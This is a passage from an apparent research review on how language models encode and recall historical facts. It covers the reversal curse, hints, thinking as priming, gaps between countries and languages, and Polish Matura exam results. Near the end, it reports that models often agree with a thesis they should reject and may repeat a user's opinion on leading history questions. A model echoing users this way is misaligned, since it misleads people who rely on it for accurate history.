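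The definitions exaggerate the difference between encoding and recall. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task and question would encode 98% of facts (1 − 0.15²) and know 52% (0.85⁴), even though the questions were no harder for it than the encoding tasks.

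Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the distortion must be smaller than that. Counting only the two direct questions, which are closer to what most users would ask, reduces it. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered both for 83% of the facts it had encoded. So out of every 100 facts, it had not encoded about 5 and could not produce another 16 that it had encoded. Recall is still the larger problem on this benchmark, but by a factor of three instead of seven.

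The choice of 0.5 as the threshold matters less, because the strongest models still had nearly all the facts encoded when Calderon and colleagues tried several other thresholds, up to 0.99.

### Asking the question backwards

A model that has read many sentences of the form "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Writers usually name the Battle of Ula before its commander, so "Who commanded at Ula?" follows the order of the text, while "Which battle did Radziwiłł win in January 1564?" reverses it.

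With thinking turned off, GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 83% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. For 40% to 50% of the facts they did not know, the larger models failed only the reverse questions. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons.

On the multiple-choice versions, however, GPT-5 passed 86% of the direct questions and 91% of the reverse ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the connection in both directions, since they can recognise the answer to a reverse question when they see it, which would make the reversal curse a failure of recall.

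That is plausible, but recognising an answer among four options takes less knowledge than producing it, and some options are easy to rule out. In the paper's example, the reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. One of the four options is Friends Again, which the question rules out. The direct question, which asks for the bassist, has no such clue. If many reverse questions are like this, the multiple-choice results overstate how well models have stored the reverse connection.

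### Supplying the start of the answer

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used another method to look for facts that are hard to reach. People struggling to remember a word can often produce it once they hear its first sound. Similarly, the researchers gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. They excluded one-token answers, since the hint would have been the whole answer.

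The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three sets of English questions. The share was between 40% and 50% for all but the three weakest models, and it did not fall as the models got larger. A random first token lowered accuracy, and a plausible but wrong one also lowered it in checks on a single model. The hint also raised accuracy in all seven languages of a multilingual test.

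One objection is that the hint itself gives the model information. A model asked for the host city of the 1900 Olympics and given the hint "P" can guess Paris without having stored the fact. Likewise, "Rad" would suggest Radziwiłł to any model that associates the family with Lithuanian armies.

To check for this, Sok and colleagues gave four models a correct and an incorrect start to an answer for the same question. Both starts led to the same type of answer, such as a place or a person, and the model had rated them about equally likely beforehand. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, where 50% would be chance. So the models hold some information about the right answer beyond what the hint gives away. But the preference is modest, and some of the corrected errors were probably good guesses.

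Reasoning also corrected many of the same errors. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least one of 16 step-by-step attempts on 77% of the questions where the hint had corrected its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. One success in 16 is a lenient standard, but the overlap suggests that hints and reasoning often help models recall the same stored facts.

### Why thinking helps

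In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. For GPT-5 the figures were about 64% and 17%, although the 17% is based on only about 100 facts. GPT-5 mini had failed to encode about 360 facts, so its figures of 52% and 19% are more reliable.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking could simply make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it could help the model recall an answer it has stored.

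Variety alone cannot make a model consistently right, but thinking increased the number of questions that models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, answered correctly almost every time. Three of the Gemma 3 models had no special training in thinking and were only instructed to reason step by step. With that instruction, they answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer consistently.

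Inference is harder to rule out. A model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it, so inference would also work better for stored facts. The main argument against inference is that the questions are simple. A model that has stored where a band first played does not need a chain of reasoning to answer.

Gekhman and colleagues provide more direct evidence from models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They tested the models on 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. Thinking helped with these at least as much as with the more complex ones, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

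The researchers first tested whether the extra computation helps by itself. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with no thinking. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the filler mattered.

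Asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with no thinking and 2018, the correct year, with either normal thinking or the long filler. The normal thinking contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web, which the model could not do.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Real thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the two question sets, so filler appears to supply most of the gain for a single attempt. But filler of any length scored lower than real thinking on the paper's main measure, which allows up to 100 attempts and gives the most weight to results at higher numbers of attempts.

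The second experiment tested whether recalling related facts helps the model answer, an effect called factual priming. The researchers extracted the facts the model had written while thinking and removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer. They then asked the question again with thinking off and the remaining facts in the prompt. The model did considerably better than it did with meaningless text of the same length. When the facts replaced the model's thinking instead of going in the prompt, it did as well on EntityQuestions as it had with its full thinking.

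One of the paper's examples asks for the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model answered Jitari Malla. When given the list of kings it had produced while thinking, with the statement naming the tenth removed, it correctly answered Birendra. When given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. This is a less clear case of recall than the paper suggests, because a model that has the first nine kings in order can work out that the tenth is whoever succeeded the ninth. The averages over many questions are better evidence, since they include questions that don't involve counting, such as who wrote a book.

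Priming can also fail when the model invents the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check each fact in the model's thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this gap probably arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. To account for this, the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with a false fact in the thinking still led to fewer correct answers, but the difference was much smaller. A false date in a chatbot's thinking is therefore a warning that its answer to a history question may be wrong, but not proof.

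Choosing attempts whose facts were all true would have raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This has limited practical use for now, because checking the facts requires a web search, and a system that can search could usually look up the answer instead.

Thinking for longer does not reliably help either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on closed-book questions. For most of them, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce false answers, and GPT-5 mini gave more false answers when it thought for longer. Some models invented details to support an answer they already favoured. This is compatible with the other results, which mostly compare thinking with no thinking. Some thinking helps a model recall facts it has stored, but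 beyond a certain point, more thinking may only add material that could be false.

### Training a model to recall better

Developers usually train models to reason on mathematics and programming, where the useful steps differ from those that help someone remember a name. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether this leaves room to improve recall. They first added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already reasoned before answering. Scores on trivia and search questions rose by 0.8 points on average, while three of the four models did slightly worse on mathematics.

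They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with reinforcement learning. The model attempted TriviaQA questions and received a reward for correct answers, regardless of its thinking. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. (The original model had scored 45.2% without thinking.) Training the model on its own successful attempts, without the rewards, raised the score only to 63.8%.

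The improvement carried over only partly to other questions. The score on Natural Questions rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA, which is much harder, it went from 3.5% to 4.1%, but the change was not statistically significant.

These rewards can only reinforce answers the model already sometimes produces, so most of the gain probably comes from facts it had stored before the training. That would also explain the result on SimpleQA. A model of this size may have stored few of the answers, in which case better recall would help little.

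The thinking did not look much better after training. Its average length on TriviaQA rose from 94 tokens to 107, but the trained model often just reached the right answer sooner. Asked for Canada's first woman prime minister, the original model replied that Canada had never had one, and the trained model named Kim Campbell. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling". Ma and Hewitt suggest that the right thinking for recall is whatever brings out the stored fact, even if it doesn't make sense to a reader.

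### Is recall now the bottleneck?

For strong models and facts like those in WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues are probably right that failed recall now causes more errors than missing knowledge. But training-data coverage may still matter. In their results, models have the most trouble recalling facts from little-read pages, most likely because the training text mentions those facts less often and in fewer ways. More text about a little-known event could therefore help a model recall it, even if the model has already encoded it.

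It is also unclear whether a fact that a model can produce in one context but not in another is really a single stored fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that different parameters support the same fact when the task changes. A model might then have learned to complete the article about Ula without having learned to answer a question about it. The failure would come from a gap in training rather than from difficulty reaching a stored fact, and the remedy might again be more varied training text.

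The encoding tasks may also overstate how many facts a model has encoded. They supply at least 30 words of the original article, which usually include the sort of related facts that Gekhman and colleagues found to help recall. The article on Paterson's band, for example, names the other three founders before the model has to supply the fourth. A strong model may sometimes guess correctly from such a passage. The screening for guessable answers should limit this, and the smallest Gemma 3 could complete only 14% of the same passages, which suggests that the answers are hard to guess. But larger models guess better, so the figures of 95% to 98% are best read as upper estimates.

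The study's choice of facts matters most for history. Calderon and colleagues wanted facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could also test small models. They used Wikipedia, which developers often repeat in training. An article's opening paragraph contains the best-known facts about its subject, and other websites often copy them. Even the "rare" facts are about subjects notable enough to have an article. The researchers also discarded questions with more than one answer, which would probably have excluded a disputed date such as the end of the sejm at Lublin.

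Most local history is not like this. The verdicts in the Lublin court books, for example, are in no encyclopedia. A small calculation shows how quickly such facts change the conclusion. With thinking on, GPT-5 failed on about 16% of WikiProfile facts, 4% because it had not encoded them and 12% because it could not recall them. Suppose a history test mixes facts of this kind with facts that appear nowhere in the training corpus, and that the model gets all of the latter wrong. If *u* is the share of absent facts, missing knowledge and failed recall cause equally many errors when:

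*u* + 0.04(1 − *u*) = 0.122(1 − *u*)

Solving for *u* gives about 0.08, so missing facts cause most of the model's errors if more than about one question in 12 concerns something it never read. With thinking off, the threshold is a little over one question in five.

The newest models tested on WikiProfile date from late 2025, and their successors may recall more of what they have stored. That would lower the threshold further, because there would be fewer recall failures to weigh against the missing facts. A test drawn from parish registers and town archives would exceed the threshold, though a quiz on the kings of Poland might not. For smaller models, missing facts are a serious problem even when the questions come from Wikipedia, as with Gemma 3 27B, which had failed to encode almost a quarter of the facts in WikiProfile.

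## Which countries' histories do models recall worst, and does the language of the question matter?

The web contains far more text about some countries than others, so models should recall Ethiopian history less well than American history. Comparisons between countries mostly support this, but the rankings depend heavily on what the questions ask about. The language of the question can also affect how much a model recalls, and sometimes which version of the past it gives.

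### Recent events in 22 countries

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons. It uses Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events, from 2015 to April 2025, for 22 countries and the world as a whole. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote 17,370 questions from the news articles and other sources that the lists cite. It also translated the questions about 16 non-English-speaking countries, bringing the total to 23,446 questions in 13 languages. Nine models answered them, and DeepSeek-V3 marked the answers. Its marks matched a human's on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

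On 12 of the 22 countries, models scored at least 20 percentage points lower than on the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the countries with the lowest scores. Some of the events asked about happened after the models' training data ended. On events before 2023, which all nine models could have read about, scores for 9 countries were still at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40. The strongest model, GPT-4.1, led GPT-4o by 14 points overall but by only 2 on events before 2023. Its newer training data evidently added recent events but barely improved its recall of older ones.

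The number of questions varies widely by country. In English, the United Kingdom has 4,242 and the Congo has 144, of which only 31 concern events before 2023. If a model gets half of those 31 right, its score has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Gaps of 40 points are too large to be due to chance, but the order of the worst countries is uncertain.

The uneven lists may also make the gaps look smaller than they are. Wikipedia lists 4,466 events for the United Kingdom and 185 for the Congo, so the British questions probably include many minor events, while the Congolese questions are more likely to be about major ones. If the questions were about equally important events, models would probably do even worse on the Congo relative to the United Kingdom.

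### Wars, leaders and lists

All of these events are recent news, and writers may have covered a country's older history differently. Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, went further back with XNationQA, a multiple-choice test on nine countries. It asks when wars began, when national leaders were born, and where UNESCO World Heritage sites and national parks are. The test covers 1,760 such facts, each in four wordings and seven languages, for a total of 49,280 questions. Each question has four options, and when the answer is a year, the wrong options are 5 to 10 years off.

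The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the two kinds of historical question, averaged over the seven languages. Mixtral 8x7B is an open model from the French company Mistral. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Country | Wars, GPT-4 | Wars, Mixtral | Leaders, GPT-4 | Leaders, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 60 | 81 | 69 |
| United Kingdom | 77 | 63 | 53 | 65 |
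| Germany | 78 | 66 | 59 | 61 |
| Spain | 59 | 54 | 55 | 55 |
| Russia | 31 | 56 | 50 | 52 |
| Japan | 82 | 69 | 46 | 59 |
| China | 94 | 73 | 63 | 59 |
| India | 71 | 63 | 56 | 55 |
| Mexico | 57 | 50 | 46 | 50 |

Both models did better on China's wars than on any other country's, and better on India's than on Spain's, so Western countries have no general advantage here. Mexico is near the bottom in every column.

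Much of this may come from the lists of wars, which Tanwar and colleagues took from English Wikipedia. The percentages for China imply that its list had only 11 wars. A short list of famous wars is easier than a long one that includes obscure campaigns, no matter how much text there is about the country as a whole.

Some of GPT-4's results are also hard to believe. It dated 62% of leaders' births correctly in English, compared with 89% for Mixtral and 80% for Llama 3 8B, which are weaker on most tests. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned fewer birth years. It may have scored lower because it declined to answer or used an unexpected format, and its 31% for Russia's wars may have a similar explanation.

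Newer models show regional gaps too. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of facts from Wikipedia tables. One question asks for the first eight presidents of the US Senate, with their positions and terms. Models lost marks for items they left out or made up. GPT-5.4 scored 36.5 out of 100 without thinking, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.7 with thinking. When the researchers gave nine of the models the source page, their scores rose by 34 to 65 points, so most of the difficulty was recall.

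Across model families, scores were highest for South America, North America and Europe and lowest for Africa and Asia. But 78% of the questions are about North America, which leaves roughly 2,000 for all the other continents combined. The test is only in English, and most of it covers sport, entertainment, politics and films since 2000. A continent whose questions lean towards an easy topic would look better known than it is. On expert-level questions about world history, regional differences are smaller.

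TiEBe gives the best evidence that models recall some countries' events much worse than others'. It is weaker evidence about history before 2015. Neither TiEBe nor XNationQA includes Poland or Lithuania, so school history examinations are a better guide to how well models recall those two countries' histories.

### Is national wealth a good stand-in for text?

Almeida and colleagues suspected that uneven training text caused the gaps. They had no counts of that text, so they compared each country's average score on events before 2023 with four national statistics from 2015. They used the logarithms of gross domestic product (GDP) and population. The table gives the Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

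| Statistic | Questions in English | Questions in the country's own language |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Human Development Index | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Population | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract reports correlations above 0.7 with indicators such as the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlations are that high only for questions in each country's own language. For questions in English, the correlation with the index is 0.52, so the index accounts for about 27% of the variation between countries. This estimate is imprecise because it covers only 22 countries, and a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.77.

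The correlations in the right-hand column are probably higher largely because of Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea. Accuracy fell sharply when questions about Ethiopia were in Amharic and questions about Papua New Guinea were in Tok Pisin. Both countries are near the bottom of the development index, so their low scores strengthen the correlation. But the same models did better on the same events in English, which suggests that the low scores come from weaker ability in those languages rather than a lack of text about the countries.

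Wealth could affect coverage because richer countries have more newspapers, publishers and people online, and more money to digitise archives. But wealth is only a proxy for how much text exists about a country, and sometimes a poor one. Nigeria and New Zealand both use English, and in 2015 Nigeria had nearly three times New Zealand's GDP and about 40 times its population, yet Wikipedia's lists contain 961 events for New Zealand and 319 for Nigeria. Present-day wealth should be an even worse guide to coverage of older history, since people have written far more about ancient Egypt and Greece than the size of those countries' economies would suggest.

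### Counting the text itself

The earlier count of country mentions in an open corpus did not show what a model learned about each country. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, linked document counts to a model's output for 110 national and regional cultures. They used OLMo-7B, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma, anyone can search. The subject was food and clothing rather than history, but the method could be adapted. It had three steps:

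1. The model completed sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each culture and topic. A second model picked out the foods or clothes.
2. For each item, the researchers searched Dolma for documents that mention it near the name of the culture and are mainly about that culture. In most cases this meant naming it at least as often as all other cultures combined.
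3. They worked out what share of all the documents about the item met this standard for each culture. If one culture's share was far above the others', they counted the item as memorised for that culture.

Miso soup counted as memorised for Japan. Chicken, which the model served to nearly everybody, did not count for anyone.

Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised items. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. On average, a culture had about 11 memorised foods but two items of clothing, and 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised clothing.

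When the model lacked a culture's own items, it often borrowed from better-covered cultures. For example, it put South Koreans in kimonos. It also assigned more of other cultures' dishes to cultures with fewer food-related documents (a correlation of −0.52). A similar error in history would be crediting a famous Polish commander with a battle that a Lithuanian won.

The main correlation may partly result from the method. Li and colleagues used document counts to decide what was memorised, then compared the result with another document count. A culture that appears in many documents has more chances to appear beside any given food. People from eight of the cultures also judged which items were typical, and their judgements agreed fairly well with the method, especially for clothing. This agreement is some evidence that the memorised items were not just artefacts of the counting.

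Even a perfect correlation across countries could not show that more text causes better recall. Countries with a lot of text also tend to have more of it in English, more repetition of the same facts, and more events that people elsewhere find interesting. A country's total amount of text also hides differences within the country and includes pages with no history in them, such as hotel listings and football results.

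A more convincing test would be an experiment in which researchers add or remove text about one country, leave the rest of the corpus alone, and test the model on that country's history. A partial version has been done with a language. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025), a small model already trained on a trillion tokens of English was trained on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese. Its score on 14 tasks in Portuguese rose from 17.4 to 27.1, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training it on another trillion tokens of English instead raised the score only to 20.9. The tasks include Brazilian university entrance examinations, but also judging whether film reviews are favourable, so much of the gain may come from handling Portuguese better rather than from knowing more about Brazil or Portugal.

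The same paper illustrates how much the answer depends on what is counted. Portuguese makes up about 2% of the pages in Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training corpora. An audit the paper cites found that less than 0.2% of the data in text, speech and video datasets came from South America. Yet South America was among the best-known continents in ListQA, which suggests that recall does not depend only on where the data comes from. People elsewhere also write about South America, and models can learn from what they write.

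### Does the country's own language help?

Asking in the local language, such as Polish or Lithuanian for the Battle of Ula, might help a model recall facts that few people have written about in English. But most models are trained on much more English than any other language, so they may answer better in English. Three tests that compare languages appear to give conflicting results about which effect is stronger.

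In TiEBe, the language of the question usually made little difference. For 10 of the 16 non-English-speaking countries, average accuracy in the local language was within about 3 points of accuracy in English. The big exceptions were Amharic and Tok Pisin, where bad translations could account for part of the drop, since DeepSeek-V3 also translated the questions. One model, Qwen2 72B, did much worse outside English mainly because it refused to answer more often, which does not show that it lacked the facts.

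On XNationQA, GPT-4 correctly dated 74% of wars when asked in English, 69% in German, 59% in Chinese and 58% in Hindi. Tanwar and colleagues often found that a model knew more about a country in English than in that country's main language. Several models did well on facts about China but badly on questions asked in Chinese.

Poor recall cannot explain some of the lowest scores. When asked in Hindi, Llama 2 7B chose the right location for only 4% of monuments, while random guessing would have scored 25%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so its score does not measure how well it recalls facts about the monuments.

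Tanwar and colleagues also found that, of the wars GPT-4 dated correctly in at least one language, it dated only 47% correctly in all seven. Lucky guesses make this figure exaggerate the inconsistency. GPT-4 answered one wording of each question in each language. If it knew nothing about a war and had a one-in-four chance of guessing the date each time, it would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.75⁷) of being right in at least one language. Most unknown wars would therefore count as known in some languages but not in others. The inconsistency is probably still real, since GPT-4 was also clearly less accurate in some languages.

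Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*. They wrote 805 questions about people, cities, landmarks and festivals in 13 countries. Each question asks which country the person or thing belongs to, and is written in 13 languages, one for each country. For example, several models correctly placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili.

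All 14 models in the study made fewer errors when the language of the question matched the country. Llama 3 70B was wrong 2.4% of the time in the matching language and 9.9% of the time in other languages. For the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 10% and 46%.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Aggarwal and colleagues compared the matching language with the average of the other 12, which include Nepali, Thai and Swahili as well as English. Models could answer a question about Greece better in Greek than in the other languages on average, and still answer it best in English.

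Guessing could also produce this gap between languages. Every answer is a country, so a model that doesn't recognise a name can pick the country where people speak the language of the question. This guess is right whenever the language matches and wrong otherwise. Suppose Llama 3 70B did not know 9.9% of the facts in any language and guessed this way three times out of four. It would be wrong about 2.5% of the time in matching languages and 9.9% in the rest, almost exactly as observed. That does not prove that it guessed, but a tester could check by counting how often a model wrongly gives the language's country for a foreign person or place.

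Spelling accounts for some of the errors. Llama 3 70B placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but when asked in Hindi, which uses a different script, it read Dijon as part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil. The names of historical figures often change even between languages that share an alphabet. For instance, the Radziwiłł who commanded at Ula is Radvila in Lithuanian.

The choice of facts probably matters most. XNationQA takes its entries from English Wikipedia, so each appears in at least one English source. This gives English an advantage it would not have for facts that only local historians have written about. A fairer test would also use local sources, and could ask in both Polish and English who scratched a note about the Union of Lublin into the castle chapel's wall. Until somebody runs such a test at scale, English seems safer for widely known events, and it makes sense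 to try the local language as well for obscure ones.

### Forgetting Popov or crediting Marconi

The accepted answer to some historical questions differs between countries. Most Italians would credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russians celebrate Alexander Popov with an annual Radio Day. If a model names Marconi when asked in Italian and Popov when asked in Russian, it may be able to recall both accounts and be repeating each country's own.

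Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, studied 21 such disputes over inventions and discoveries. They asked 11 models in 12 languages who was responsible, either as an open question or with two rivals named. They ran each prompt five times and collected 75,896 usable answers. They used other language models to record which claimants each answer named, and two of these models agreed on 98.4% of the decisions they both made.

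Only 4.6% of answers gave one claimant as settled fact and left out every rival, but the language of the question still affected which claimants appeared. Models named Popov in 85% of answers in Russian, 37 percentage points more than in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, who made movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, 19 points more often in Chinese, and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont 15 points more often in Portuguese. The rates for Marconi, Newton, Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers changed by 2 points at most, because models named them almost every time in every language.

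Over all the claimants, a question in the matching language multiplied the odds of being named by about 1.8 (95% interval 1.33 to 2.43). If *p* is the chance of being named in other languages, the chance in the matching language becomes:

1.8*p* / (1 − *p* + 1.8*p*)

The same effect of language on the odds would raise a claimant whom models otherwise name half the time to 64%, but one they name 98% of the time only to 98.9%, so a famous claimant can show almost no change. The actual effect on the odds was somewhat weaker for dominant claimants, and stronger for those whom their countries honour with more holidays, banknotes, statues and other tributes.

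Guey and colleagues describe this as a form of everyday nationalism, but accept that the mechanism may just be which names appear together in each language's training text. That explanation is probably enough. If Russian texts about the radio mention Popov more often than English ones do, a model predicting the next word in Russian is more likely to mention him. Coverage then matters within each language as well as in the corpus as a whole.

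As with the disputed facts in ElephantBench, a name's absence from an answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. To find out whether a model can recall Popov in English, a tester would have to ask about him directly in English, for instance what he demonstrated in 1895. If the model answers correctly, it had the fact and left it out of the earlier answer. If it can answer only in Russian, it has the fact but fails to recall it in English.

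Disputes over national history are harder to resolve because the accounts differ in more than a name. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, tested 13 models on 14 contested statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models had to answer yes or no, rate their agreement from 1 to 10, and then write a short essay.

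For some statements, the language hardly mattered. In all four languages, models almost always agreed that the Antonescu regime was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust in Romania. For other statements, the answers varied by language. Hungarian answers scored only 0.38 for agreement with the overall consensus, where 1 is complete agreement, on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918. Russian answers scored 0.31 on whether the population, language and culture of Dacia continued after the Romans withdrew, and 0.15 on whether Ceaușescu's early contributions to public welfare were "irrefutable".

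Chance accounts for some of the variation. When Cocu and colleagues asked each yes-or-no question four times, models gave the same answer every time in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. Random answers would all match only 12.5% of the time, so most of the answers reflect some stable tendency. That tendency could be a national account of history, but a model that can recall little about Dacia and tends to answer yes to any statement would also be consistent. Translating a word like "irrefutable" could also shift its meaning slightly and change many answers at once. These effects are hard to separate with 14 statements.

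The statements also mix factual disputes with moral ones. One concerns the share of Transylvania's people who were Romanian, which census figures can help settle. Another calls the Treaty of Trianon, which confirmed Hungary's loss of the region, an injustice, and census figures cannot settle that. If a model gives different population figures in Hungarian and Romanian, at least one answer may be wrong, but it may recall the same facts in both languages even if its verdicts on the treaty differ.

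Follow-up questions can help distinguish these cases. Suppose a model describes the Union of Lublin as a voluntary agreement when asked in Polish, but emphasises the pressure on the Grand Duchy when asked in Lithuanian. A tester could then ask in Polish why many of the Lithuanian lords had left the sejm by March 1569. If the model explains their protest, it could recall the fact in Polish but left it out of its first answer. If it can explain the protest in Lithuanian but not in Polish, the first Polish answer omitted the fact because the model failed to recall it in that language.

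## How do models perform on tests of one country's history?

School history exams in Poland and Lithuania mix questions about the pupils' own country with questions about the rest of the world. Both kinds are in the same language and marked under the same rules, which avoids some of the problems of comparing scores between countries. The best models do about equally well on both kinds, but weaker models usually do worse on national history.

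### The Polish Matura

In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the official history papers from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 Matura, the exam Polish pupils sit at the end of secondary school. They chose an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

The three papers contain 112 short questions. Some ask for a name or a choice between options, others for a decision with a few sentences of justification. The questions come with source material such as a chronicle extract, a map or a family tree, so they are not closed-book, but most also require outside knowledge. Each paper ends with an essay, for which pupils choose one of three topics. The models wrote on all three. Each model answered every question and wrote every essay three times, in Polish, producing 2,688 short answers and 216 essays. The researchers applied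 the official marking rules, and an experienced Matura examiner checked the marks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%. The human average was 44.1%, and every model was at or above the 94th centile. But the pupils were a very mixed group. *Sprawozdanie za rok 2024* (Kowalczyk, Palkij and Suski, 2024) reports an average of 45% for pupils from general secondary schools and 15% for those from technical schools. At least one pupil got full marks.

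Subtracting the essay marks from the published totals gives approximate scores for the short questions:

| Model | Short questions (%) | Essays (average out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 95 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 86 | 14.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 86 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 13.5 |

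### Why the essays hardly separate the models

The essay marks separate GPT-4o from the other models but show little else. For one topic in the Central Examination Board's (CKE) 2025 paper, *Egzamin maturalny Formuła 2023 Historia Poziom rozszerzony*, pupils have to take a position on the claim that Władysław Jagiełło was the most outstanding Polish king of his dynasty, and support their position with military, constitutional and socio-economic arguments.

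The marking scheme, *Egzamin maturalny z historii* (2025), allows an essay up to 12 marks for its argument and up to 3 for coherence. Full marks for argument require detailed and relevant facts on each of the three aspects, and an essay loses at most 3 marks for factual errors. A model that writes fluently and knows the school syllabus can meet these criteria almost every time.

Trzoss and colleagues also examined topics where they expected the writer to reject the thesis or accept only part of it. One such thesis was that wars with Turkey did the most to cause Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 fully agreed with the thesis in 67% of these essays, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 11%. (These percentages suggest six of nine essays and one of nine.) Yet essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks, and those that took the right side averaged 14.69.

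The researchers conclude that the essay rewards fluency more than historical thinking. But the 2025 marking scheme does not specify a correct position, so examiners following it had no reason to deduct marks for agreeing with a thesis. The models' tendency to agree is still a problem, because a chatbot asked a leading question about history may simply repeat the user's opinion.

### Polish history against world history

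On the short questions, almost every model scored higher on world history than on Polish history. The difference was negligible for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points for the other six. Grok 4 scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history, where it fell behind GPT-5.4. The models' scores differed most on questions about the twentieth century, especially communist Poland.

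These gaps are based on few questions. The papers cover Polish and world history about equally, so each subject has roughly 56 short questions. A model that always fails one Polish question loses about 1.8 points, so two such questions would more than account for the smallest gap, and about six would account for the largest. If the questions were a random sample of what an examiner might ask, even the largest gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions and a few awkward ones about Poland could have lowered most of their scores.

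The Polish questions may also have been harder. Kowalczyk and colleagues list the share of marks that pupils earned on each question in 2024. On the first 32 questions, sorted roughly by topic, pupils averaged about 43% on world history and 40% on Polish history. Adjusting for this gap makes little difference. If the Polish questions reduced a model's odds of success by the same proportion as the pupils', a model that scored 90% on world history would still score about 89% on Polish history.

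But pupils' results are a poor measure of how obscure the questions are, because pupils have studied Polish history in more depth. A Polish history question that they find only slightly harder than a world history question may be about a much more obscure fact.

### Which document came first?

Question 11 of the 2025 paper has extracts from three constitutions:

- Extract A gives legislative power to a Congress made up of a Senate and a House of Representatives.
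- Extract B gives executive power to a Directory of five members.
- Extract C declares the king's person sacred and describes a royal council that includes the primate and five ministers.

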